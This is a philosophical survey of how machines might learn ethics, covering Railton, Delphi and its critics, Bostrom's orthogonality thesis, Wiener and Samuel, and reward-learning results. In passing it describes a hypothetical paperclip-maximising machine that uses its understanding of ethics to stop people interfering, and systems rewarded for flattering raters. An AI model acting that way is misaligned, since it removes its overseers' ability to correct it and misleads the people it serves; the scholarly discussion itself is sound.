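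Railton's account also requires something that a machine cannot learn from prediction. He says that a machine could do without reliving other people's experiences if it modelled their states well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals. Failed predictions can improve the model, but even an accurate model does not ensure that the machine gives those goals weight, since a bully can use accurate knowledge of what hurts people to hurt them. Children may give weight to other people's goals because of an early disposition to cooperate. In a machine, that weight would have to come from the designers or from some further kind of training.

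### Whether ethics and knowledge share roots

Railton has an argument that could close part of this gap. He suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethical considerations have a common root, so it would be hard to remove the second from a highly intelligent system without damaging the first.

Railton reasons that most human intelligence is social. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good as two-year-old chimpanzees at solving problems alone, but unlike even adult chimpanzees, they can spontaneously join others in a shared task and then share the gains. Language also depends on cooperation, because listening is worthwhile only if enough speakers are sincere and try to be helpful. Railton applies the same point to self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own for strategic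 advantage.

He also cites research finding that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and impulse control, and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as for others. These deficits help explain why they struggle to keep to long-term plans, and they contradict the common portrayal of psychopaths as cold and brilliant. If ethics were a separate addition to intelligence, it would be surprising for the two to fail together.

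This evidence is only suggestive, because a single disturbance of brain development might damage two separate abilities, and a machine need not have those abilities arranged as they are in a brain. Railton also accepts that people with Machiavellian personalities can be intelligent and can do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building and sustaining one. He adds that such people favour the economically "rational" strategy in games of trust, which is not the main disposition of any known human community. This is a good reason to think that a community of inquirers needs ethics, but it does not show that every capable member does.

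### Moral skill, and feedback that may be wrong

In the 1990s, the philosopher Paul Churchland explained how a neural network could hold moral knowledge without rules. When a network processes an input, the activity of its internal units can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Training moves the points so that similar inputs land close together. A network that has learned to recognise faces has a region for each familiar face, with a typical example, or prototype, near the middle. Churchland held that a morally competent person has such regions for cruelty, kindness, betrayal and many other things, and can recognise a betrayal as directly as a friend's face.

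Churchland's account adds a mechanism to Railton's story about development. It also explains why moral arguments are so often about how to describe something. One person may see an employee who leaks documents as a traitor, while another sees someone raising an alarm, and each is trying to get the other to apply a different prototype. But a network can become equally skilled with bad prototypes. A child who grows up among people who kill for family honour may learn to recognise "dishonour" quickly and accurately. Churchland compared moral learning with science and thought that communities improve their prototypes through experience of living by them. That works for practices that make life worse for everyone, but an unjust practice that benefits the people in power can last for centuries.

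The AI researcher Abram Demski addressed the problem of faulty teachers in *Learning Normativity* (2020). A rater who approves an answer may be mistaken, so developers write guidelines for raters. The guidelines may also be mistaken, as may the principles behind them. Ordinary training treats the feedback at one of these levels as final. Demski proposed that a system should learn from feedback at every level and treat none of it as perfect, so that a comment on how to judge answers could lead the system to reinterpret ratings it had already received. Language works somewhat like this. No speaker of English is an infallible authority, but speakers correct one another and sometimes agree that a common way of speaking is confused.

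There are infinitely many levels, so people cannot give feedback on all of them. Demski proposes that the system also learn habits of judgement that carry over from one level to another, so that it can continue to higher levels as people would have done. He accepts that human philosophical judgement is not perfectly definite. People could stop teaching once the machine was uncertain about roughly the same things as they were.

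Demski describes a learner that could use moral feedback as evidence without copying every verdict, which neither Railton nor Churchland spells out. He proposes a research agenda and does not claim to have built such a learner. The learner could still pick up prejudices that people hold consistently, because a bias that appears in the verdicts, the guidelines and the principles would give it no conflict to resolve.

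### The Delphi experiment

The largest direct test of learning from moral judgements is Delphi, a system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released in 2021. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. Delphi answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

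The researchers combined existing collections of judgements into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million entries. Most come from Social Chemistry, whose creators took situations from sources such as Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum and the Dear Abby advice column, and paid online workers to write rules of thumb about them. The workers whose demographics are known were mainly white, educated Americans. The researchers trained Delphi, a language model with 11 billion weights, to reproduce the judgements. Delphi learned from labels through supervised learning, not from rewards or from interacting with people.

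*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives the results in more detail. It also reports results for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, and the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer.

| System | Good, neutral or bad | Bad or not bad | Agree or disagree with a moral statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |
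| GPT-3 without examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |

*Agreement with the workers' labels on unseen entries, from the 2021 report by Jiang and colleagues.*

The last column is probably the easiest test. The researchers produced many of its statements by automatically reversing a rule of thumb, which turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The usually quoted figure for Delphi, 92.8%, comes from a separate test in which workers judged whether its written verdicts were plausible. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached 79.5% without examples. Both comparison models are now old, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do without special training.

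Delphi also handled situations unlike those in its training data. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new ones by adding details to simple actions, and Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly. It answered "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. When an added detail changed people's judgements, Delphi's judgements always moved in the same direction, but by the same amount in only 74.5% of cases. After training on just 100 more examples, it detected hate speech better than similar models without moral training, including a type of hate speech absent from those examples. A system that had only memorised verdicts on actions could not do this, so the results are good evidence that Delphi tracks some of the features that people's moral judgements depend on.

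Delphi's failures were also systematic. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers denied the right in 1.3% of all combinations, but in about 6% of those that described people by wealth or class. When the researchers wrote "should have the right", the overall share fell to 0.2%. They took this as a sign that the model had learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. Some of its answers to the first wording may instead have reflected which rights people have in practice. Its knowledge of customs was also uneven. It correctly labelled kissing on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find this offensive.

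According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

### Whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it

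Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better accuracy would not fix the problem and call any such system "unsafe at any accuracy". Their reasoning starts from the training objective, which is typically a logarithmic loss. Because this is a proper score, the system does best when the probability it gives to each judgement equals the share of people who made that judgement. If 70% of the workers call an action wrong, the ideal model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7. At best, therefore, it reproduces the opinions of one population at one time. But Delphi's users see "it's wrong" instead of "70% of these workers disapprove". Talat and colleagues hold that this turns a description of opinion into a prescription, whatever the system's makers intended.

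Talat and colleagues compare this with a well-known contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that a scale could check. A majority in some parts of Europe holds hostile views about Roma people, and averaging those views does not bring us closer to the truth about how to treat Roma people. Talat and colleagues regard ethics as a continuing public argument in which dissenters, such as opponents of slavery, sometimes turn out to have been right. Delphi cannot take part in that argument, and nobody is clearly responsible for its answers. They also object that the data mix morality with other things. For example, Delphi calls it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible medical advice but has little to do with ethics. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique,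 adds that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about one's desires, one's goals or the rules, and that only the question about rules could count as ethical.

Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi predicts judgements without endorsing them and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend mixing moral and social rules by citing psychologists who find no coherent line between the two. They think that learning from many people's views of simple cases leaves less room for the researchers' own values than a list of principles would. They agree that popular judgement needs correction and appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethical theory should both adjust principles to fit considered judgements and reject judgements that conflict with sound principles.

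Researchers built a system that breaks a situation into parts, rephrases it, collects Delphi's verdict on each piece, and adds verdicts from rules such as "do not kill". It then discards verdicts that conflict with the rest and takes a majority vote. Delphi alone was neutral on "mass genocide for greater good", while the combined system judged it negatively. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on a set of difficult, morally charged cases from the public website, but fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

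Calling Delphi descriptive defends it as a research tool, but the researchers also used it to make choices. In one application, it chose among possible sentences for a story using its predictions of approval. The objection of Talat and colleagues applies once a system uses predicted approval to decide what to do. The combined system answers part of that objection, but its corrections came from rules that people chose. Delphi also leaves Railton's proposal largely untested, because it learned from written verdicts on short descriptions, whereas the infants Railton describes learn by living with people who respond to what they do. And it has no way to tell a teacher that a rule is unfair, as the four-year-olds he describes do.

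### From what people approve to what is right

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that the underlying difficulty is logical, because no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what someone ought to do. For example, "this is right" does not follow from "most people approve of this". Someone could add the premise that machines ought to share our values, but that premise needs a justification too. Removing biased judgements from the data does not avoid the problem, since developers first need a standard for what counts as biased. Learning that standard from the same data would be circular.

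The difficulty is partly one of moral luck, which arises when a person's moral standing depends on things outside that person's control. A learner does not control its data. The same network, trained on judgements from a slave-owning society, would have learned to rate slavery as acceptable. It would also have passed its tests, because the test cases would have come from the same people. Approval can also mislead by rewarding a system for flattering the people who give it, but in this example the system would have gone wrong by learning their honest but mistaken views.

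Kim and colleagues propose that philosophers supply principles they can defend by argument and that the machine learn only facts, so that no learned opinion acts as a moral premise. One principle might permit an action only if the action would still achieve its purpose when everyone with the same reasons did the same. Whether it would is a factual question, which a machine could learn to answer from data.

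Railton agrees that approval is not the standard. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he points out that average opinion has changed greatly in 200 or 300 years, so "opinion sampling" cannot settle what is right. He thinks a machine should learn the practice of moral criticism, through which people correct their opinions. A defender of his view can add that learning differs from deduction. A child comes to recognise cruelty without deriving it from factual premises, just as an infant learns that unsupported things fall without proving it. The people who judge whether arguments for Kim and colleagues' principles succeed also learned to make such judgements, and Kim and colleagues themselves cite research showing that professional ethicists' intuitions are as open to bias as other people's.

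So the circle is not unique to machines, and it resembles the one that Putnam and Siegel found in attempts to justify norms of evidence by their success. It does more harm in ethics, because a learner with bad habits of prediction will usually see its predictions fail eventually, whereas a learner that has absorbed a society's prejudices may predict that society perfectly. Such a learner can discover its errors only if it gives weight to something besides accurate prediction, such as the testimony of the people it harms or a conflict between those prejudices and its own objection to cruelty. This is how some people in slave-owning societies came to recognise that slavery was wrong. Consistency alone would not have been enough, since they could also have made their views consistent by caring less about cruelty.

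### Whether learned intuitions are reliable

Even someone who learns from the right experiences may end up with intuitions that respond to the wrong things. Much of this argument concerns trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts in a way that kills another person. Most people accept some ways of saving the five and reject others. Some psychologists think this is because people automatically recoil from using their own muscles to harm somebody. If they are right, the intuition is no guide to ethics, since the use of muscles seems morally irrelevant.

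Railton tested this explanation on his students at the University of Michigan with two new cases, Wave and Beckon. He also asked how they would feel about a roommate who had taken the action.

| Case | Action that saves the five | Students who approve | Usual effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley towards one worker | about 80% | No change |
| Loop | Divert it onto a loop, where one worker's body stops it | about 80% | No change |
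| Wave | Wave the five off the track, which also draws another worker onto it | 70–90% | No change |
| Beckon | Lure a man onto the track, where his body stops the trolley | about 35% | Less trust |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge, so that his body stops the trolley | 25–30% | Less trust |

*Typical results of Railton's classroom polls.*

Beckon involves no physical force, but most of the students Railton polled still reject it. He suggests that they imagine what sort of person would do such a thing, and that this is a sensible use of experience. He cites studies in which people who would push the man scored higher on average for psychopathy and lower for altruism. He calls his polls only suggestive, because they were not controlled experiments.

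Railton's results make it harder to dismiss the intuitions as reflexes, but they do not show that the intuitions are right. An action that only an untrustworthy person would normally take may still be best in a very unusual case. The psychologist Joshua Greene argued in 2014 that automatic moral reactions deserve less trust on unfamiliar problems, because evolution, culture and personal experience have not had a chance to train them. Railton also accepts that infants come to favour familiar people, and later people from their own group, so even a sophisticated model of other people can be biased towards some of them.

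Railton replies that learned intuitions remain open to correction. He cites other researchers' work as evidence that learning through shared activities and goals can help to counteract implicit bias, and he describes how intuitions changed in his own classes. At first only 35% of students wanted self-driving cars to swerve to save five pedestrians when this would kill the passenger. Over several years the share rose to 65%, and the early difference between this case and one in which a bystander died tended to disappear during a term's discussion. These changes show that moral intuitions can respond to argument, but we cannot tell from the polls whether the students moved towards the truth. Researchers who test norm learning in language models face a similar difficulty, since they need some view of which details of a case ought to matter.

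### Rational without being good

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. His best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine might understand human ethics very well and use that understanding to keep people from interfering. The formula for expected utility is compatible with such a goal because it doesn't specify which outcomes have a high value.

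If the thesis is true, a machine could learn everything about rationality that feedback can teach and still not become good. It might also learn to predict moral judgements without being motivated by them. Delphi can already predict such judgements to a limited extent, and it has no goals that would lead it to act on its verdicts.

Railton's claim that ethics and knowledge share roots and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis can both be true, although they appear to conflict. Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while Railton's claim is about what tends to happen when an intelligent being develops alongside others. Machines that developed as partners in shared projects might usually acquire some concern for their partners, even if someone could also build a machine without it.

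Railton goes further and suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that a superintelligent machine should be able to see that people are worth more to it as partners than as servants or "fodder". This depends on whether people can help or harm the machine. If it could do everything better by itself, it would have less reason to cooperate. It would have even less reason to look after people who can offer nothing in return, such as the very ill, whom most moral views would protect. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits has learned prudence. To act ethically, it would also have to give other people's interests intrinsic weight, which Railton includes in his account of empathy, and the orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee this.

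### Whether there are moral truths to track

A system can track a norm of ethics only if something makes a moral judgement correct. Moral realists hold that moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On their view, human judgements are like readings from an imperfect instrument, and a machine that combined many readings and corrected for known faults could in principle produce more accurate judgements than the people who supplied them. But realism also allows that everyone could be wrong, and it provides no independent way to check. As Railton points out in the interview, believing in one true morality does not help much until someone can say how to discover it.

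Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this independent kind, but they disagree about what follows. Someone who thinks that right and wrong depend on people's attitudes can treat data about attitudes as directly relevant. They must then decide whose attitudes count, and averaging everyone's is itself a moral choice. Constructivists hold that the right principles are those that people would accept under suitable conditions, such as being informed and impartial. On this view, a machine could still make moral mistakes, and could learn to correct them by better working out what people would accept under those conditions. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false. They would say that a machine can learn how people moralise, and perhaps how to keep the peace among them, but that there is no moral knowledge for it to acquire.

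The history of moral opinion does not settle whether realism or anti-realism is correct. A realist may say that slavery was abolished because arguments and testimony helped people discover that it had always been wrong. An anti-realist can explain abolition by the spread of sympathy, political struggle and people's wish to make their attitudes consistent. Both can also explain why the child objects to an unfair rule, since she might be perceiving unfairness or expressing a disposition that helps groups cooperate.

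Railton is a realist, but he thinks that pragmatists, Kantians and constructivists could accept most of his argument. All of them expect moral thought to be impartial, to treat similar cases alike and to take other people's interests seriously. He therefore suggests building machines that keep to what well-supported theories agree on, as an engineer might build a robot whose conclusions both sides in a dispute about statistics could accept. A machine could learn a good deal of ordinary decency this way. It would get much less help with questions on which the theories disagree, such as how much animals' interests count against people's.

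## The case that learned behaviour only reflects its design

People who think a trained machine only reflects its design can accept most of the evidence that machines learn. They point out that someone chose the Brier score, someone collected the moral verdicts that Delphi learned from, and someone decided that the weights should move towards lower loss. On their view, the machine's standards are those people's standards, passed on through training.

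Lovelace had made a similar claim about the Analytical Engine, and Turing had answered it. In 1960, two people who knew learning machines well revived the argument in *Science*.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers. The simplest checkers programs give fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then play the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games to find the weights that best match the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers. He thought they showed originality in both their tactics and their choice of weights.

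Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they would understand it too late because machines work so much faster. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realised that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy its own country if the rules for victory left out something the country cared about.

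Samuel, who had built a learning checkers program at IBM, replied in September. In the shortened version in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argues that the intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. He writes that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

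Samuel's own program shows what he meant by putting something in. It looked several moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would always make the move that was worst for the program, and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. In his 1959 paper, Samuel reported that the program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, an incomplete list of features that might matter, and what he called a sense of direction, but not the right weights.

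But Samuel fixed the sign of one feature, so that the program always counted having more pieces than its opponent as good. If he had reversed the sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. He also had to make the program finish games it was winning. With two kings against one, almost every position leads to a win eventually, so a program that looks only for winning positions can move between them forever without winning. Samuel reduced the size of a score slightly for each move of delay, so that the program chose quick wins and slow losses. He said that several early attempts at machine learning had failed because people had not properly accounted for this.

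Wiener and Samuel were partly answering different questions. Wiener asked whether people can foresee and control what a learning machine does, while Samuel was explaining where its aims come from. The bottle factory fits Samuel's view, since the machine does exactly what its owner told it to do, but it also shows a weakness in that view, because nobody intended to fill a warehouse with bottles. If a programmer reversed the sign in the checkers program by mistake, the program would learn to lose skilfully. Samuel might call this a malfunction, but no part of the machine would be broken. The aim would come from what the programmer wrote, so the design view is more plausible as a claim about design choices than about designers' intentions.

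Neither man had evidence from anything like today's systems. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the checkers program a monumental achievement for its day but says it never lived up to the claims made for it. Samuel had also chosen a method in which the designer decides what kinds of thing the machine can learn. The alternative he described was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he thought was far from practical. Modern systems are much closer to that alternative, and their designers specify far fewer of the features the systems respond to.

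Wiener had once been closer to Samuel's position. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a 1952 paper in which Wiener wrote that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. Samuel thought the paper was level-headed and that Wiener's later fears had proved largely unjustified.

### Johnson on designers and their systems

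Deborah Johnson, who works on the ethics of technology, developed a more careful version of the design view. In *Computer systems* (2006), she accepts that computers meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency, but argues that they fail the other because they have no mental states. Even if they had mental states, she adds, they would lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

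Johnson still distinguishes computers morally from rocks, because people create and deploy computers on purpose. A computer therefore has a kind of intentionality, or directedness towards an end, that remains connected to the intentions of those people. When someone acts with a computer, the designer, the system and the user are all components of the action. If a bank's program unfairly refuses a loan, for instance, "the computer decided" is a poor excuse, since people chose what the program would count as a risk and other people chose to rely on it.

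Learning makes it harder to assign blame in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing, because the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what it does. Johnson's supporters could reply that somebody still decided to release a system that nobody could control. That seems right, but being responsible for a system's behaviour is different from being the source of its standards. For example, a parent may have to pay for a window their child broke, even though they never taught the child to throw stones.

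Samuel's slogan about what people put in combines two claims. The first is that a system's design has to determine what the system should do wherever the data do not. The second is that a standard the system acquires in this way belongs to its designers and not to the system. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### What the data leave open

Suppose a machine has to learn when it is wrong to make a statement. It knows whether each statement was true and whether the speaker believed it. People have labelled three of the four kinds of case, but not the failed lie, in which someone tries to deceive but accidentally tells the truth.

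| Statement | Speaker believes it is | Label in training | Rule A: never say what you believe is false | Rule B: never say what is false and you believe is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| False | True | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| False | False | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| True | False | None | Wrong | Acceptable |

There are 16 ways of giving four cases one of two labels. Fourteen of them conflict with the training data, which leaves only rules A and B. Now take any learner at all, and let q be the probability that it calls the failed lie wrong. If rule A is correct, the learner is right with probability q. If rule B is correct, it is right with probability 1 − q. Its average over the two rules is

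(q + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1/2

Since q has dropped out, no learner does better than any other, however sophisticated it is. The same argument works for larger problems. For any unlabelled case, every rule that fits the training data has a partner that differs from it only on that case, so exactly half of these rules give each label. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result, now known as no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s.

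The proof gives every consistent rule the same weight, but some rules may be more common in the world than others. If nine out of ten communities condemn failed lies, a learner that leans towards rule A will be right about 90% of them. But it could not have learned to lean that way from the three labels. A learner therefore needs an inductive bias to generalise, and the bias has to suit the world it is used in. Putnam made this point about people with his example of the Inuit speaker, and the theorem extends it to every possible learner.

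The claim about information is partly correct, because designers influence a system's inductive bias when they choose its architecture, learning rule and the form of its data. For example, if they had not recorded what speakers believed, the system could not have learned either rule, because the data would not have distinguished a lie from an honest mistake.

However, designers can influence a bias without choosing its results. A team might train a network on the three kinds of case without thinking about failed lies, and find out only afterwards that it condemns them. The team could then close this gap by labelling some failed lies, but real situations differ in too many ways for people to label them all. Earlier training can also supply a bias. A language model that has read many discussions of lying may already lean towards rule A, and later feedback may mostly bring out what it learned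 from them. That earlier training needed an inductive bias too, so data alone can never determine what a model learns. But that bias may be as general as a preference for simple patterns, which is very different from an opinion about lying.

### Opposite preferences, same behaviour

Labelling more cases can fill some gaps in what a machine learns, but in 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described one that no amount of observed behaviour can fill. A machine that tries to learn what people want by watching what they do must infer both their preferences and how well they act on them, because people make mistakes.

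Let π be a person's policy, covering everything the person would do in every situation. An explanation of π has two parts. A reward R represents the person's preferences, and a planner p represents the way the person turns preferences into behaviour, mistakes included. The explanation fits if p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner p*, which does with any preferences what p would do with the reverse of those preferences:

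p*(R) = p(−R)

If p* is given the reversed preferences, the two reversals cancel:

p*(−R) = p(R) = π

A checkers player who keeps winning may want to win and choose her moves well, or she may want to lose and always choose the worst moves for that aim. Both explanations predict the same moves in every game she could play, so the second fits her behaviour exactly as well as the first.

People would dismiss the second explanation as absurd, but it is only slightly more complicated than the first, since a computer program that represents it needs just two more minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, including one in which the person has no preferences and simply behaves as π describes. The explanation that most people would accept, with ordinary preferences and a long list of human weaknesses,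 is probably more complicated than these. A machine that selects simple explanations may therefore move away from the right one.

Both explanations predict the player's moves equally well, but if the machine is supposed to help her, one would lead it to help her win and the other to help her lose. She could say "I want to win", but saying this is also behaviour, and under the absurd explanation it can count as another badly chosen move. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the machine needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions are normative. It might assume, for example, that people usually mean what they say and do not fail at everything they attempt.

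This creates a difficulty for Railton's account of how infants learn about others. An infant who treats a carer as wanting things will predict the carer better, but correct predictions cannot show whether the carer wants to comfort the infant or wants the opposite and is very bad at achieving it. Infants presumably never consider the second possibility, because they start with assumptions that exclude it. A machine needs similar assumptions, but this does not mean that engineers must write each one down. Nor does it mean that a machine relying on them has only borrowed the engineers' understanding of people, since an infant does not seem to have borrowed its understanding from evolution.

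### Where moral content enters

Design can settle moral questions in many parts of a system. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that whether a reinforcement learner's behaviour counts as moral must depend on the moral status of its states, actions, rewards, learning algorithm or policy. A robot that helps nurses on a hospital ward could acquire moral content in any of these parts.

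| Part | What it is | A choice with moral content |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the system can register about its situation | Whether the robot can register that a patient is afraid |
| Actions | What the system can do | Whether it can stop and call a nurse |
| Rewards | The scores that training tries to increase | How many minutes of saved time make up for a patient's distress |
| Learning algorithm | How experience changes the system | Whether it may learn by making mistakes with real patients |
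| Policy | The behaviour that results | Which of several trained versions the hospital uses |

*The parts are those that Knoks and Slavkovik list; the hospital examples are illustrations.*

Knoks and Slavkovik examine some earlier attempts to train moral agents. In "Cake or Death", from 2016, an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can act at once or ask a companion first. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the wrong action earns nothing, baking at once earns 0.5 on average, killing at once earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2. The agent therefore learns to ask. If the answer is "kill", it kills, which is right according to the designers' reward. The agent can find out which standard the designers set, but it has no way to find out that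 the standard is monstrous.

In another project, the designers gave an agent separate rewards for several values, which they ranked in a fixed order. The agent does as well as it can by the highest value before it considers the next. Knoks and Slavkovik think separate rewards are an improvement, because there are usually several moral reasons for or against an action, but they object to the fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. The designers ruled out this variation before the agent learned anything, so no experience could have corrected the ranking.

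A third project taught an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, which stood in for behaving ethically. The agent learned one policy from demonstrations and another from the game's usual points, and another algorithm switched between them. By adjusting a setting, the researchers could make the agent eat fewer ghosts or score more points. The demonstrators supplied the constraint, and the researchers decided how much weight to give it. Knoks and Slavkovik see no principled basis for calling the result moral, because the constrained policy's rewards mixed the intended ethical penalties with ordinary points.

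These examples support the claim about information better than the theorem does, because one can identify the choice that settled each moral question. But they are small systems in which designers specified nearly everything. When people train a reward model on thousands of comparisons, no single designer decides how much a patient's distress matters, although designers still decide whose comparisons to use.

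### Whether learning makes a state the machine's own

The claim about ownership needs an account of what would make a standard belong to a system. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that learning is essential for behaviour to count as a creature's own action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that Dretske's account requires an internal state R to correlate with some feature E of the environment. The system must also learn to produce a type of behaviour B when in state R, and must learn this partly because R correlates with E.

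A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. When it looks at a red pellet, its visual system enters a certain state. It pecks, the pellet tastes good, and over time the state begins to cause pecking. This connection forms because the state occurred when red pellets were present in the bird's own past. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that what it represents helps to explain why the bird pecks.

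A thermostat also has a part that changes when the room gets cold, and this change turns on the heating. But it does so because an engineer knew about the correlation and built the thermostat to use it. We have to mention what the engineer knew to explain why the cold turns on the heating, whereas we explain the bird's pecking by what happened to the bird. If Dretske is right, Samuel's claim is true of thermostats but false of many trained networks, whose designers often do not know which correlations the networks have come to use.

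Dretske himself did not draw this conclusion. According to Butlin, *Can intelligence be artificial?* (Dretske, 1993) held that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence must be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in his earlier book *Explaining Behavior*. Perhaps Dretske meant that engineers cannot install intelligence ready-made. If so, his argument would not count against a network that learns after people have built it, but any intelligence it gained that way would be non-artificial, even if a company owned the network.

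*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) raises doubts about whether the learning requirement excludes even ready-made states. A machine can acquire a state before that state represents anything, so engineers could build in a state that was bound to become a representation once the machine began to deal with its surroundings. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected more fundamentally that it is not clear why learning should have this special role when evolution or design could connect the same states to the same behaviour. Butlin replies that without the requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. He adds that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew, but accepts that a full defence would take more. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the requirement on different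 grounds, arguing that agents need control over what they do and acquire it by learning.

Dennett's objection does not help the design view. If the origin of the connections doesn't matter, then coming from a designer cannot disqualify them. If it does matter, as Dretske thought, then machines that learn have connections with the right sort of origin. Companies run many copies of a trained network, and these are a harder case because a new copy has had no experiences of its own, although learning produced all of its weights.

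### Functions and goals

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training it developed patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas, and these came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it does not seem to pursue any goal. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has the function of pumping blood and can do this well or badly without being an agent.

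He proposes that an agent must also learn to produce outputs because of what they lead to. AlexNet could not learn this, because its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner's action helps to determine the situation it faces afterwards. Butlin's example is a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used Q-learning, in which the system estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves this estimate in the direction of

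R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

In a simple game, the player can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or go through a door worth nothing to reach a chest worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half of the formula's result to the estimate. The first time the system goes through the door, its estimate for the door stays at 0, but when it opens the chest, its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The second time, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for the door, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1, so the system now prefers the door because of the chest behind it, although the door itself has never earned a point.

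In Butlin's view, this sort of history gives the whole system a goal, so its actions can succeed or fail. Training gives functions to AlexNet's features but does not give the network itself a goal. The method of training matters even when the behaviour is the same. If engineers used supervised learning to make a second network copy the Atari player move for move, the copy would not be an agent, because it would have been trained to match moves and not to reach a high score. A system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent either, since its choices do not change the situation it faces next. But an agent remains one after its designers stop training it, because its behaviour still comes from the right sort of learning.

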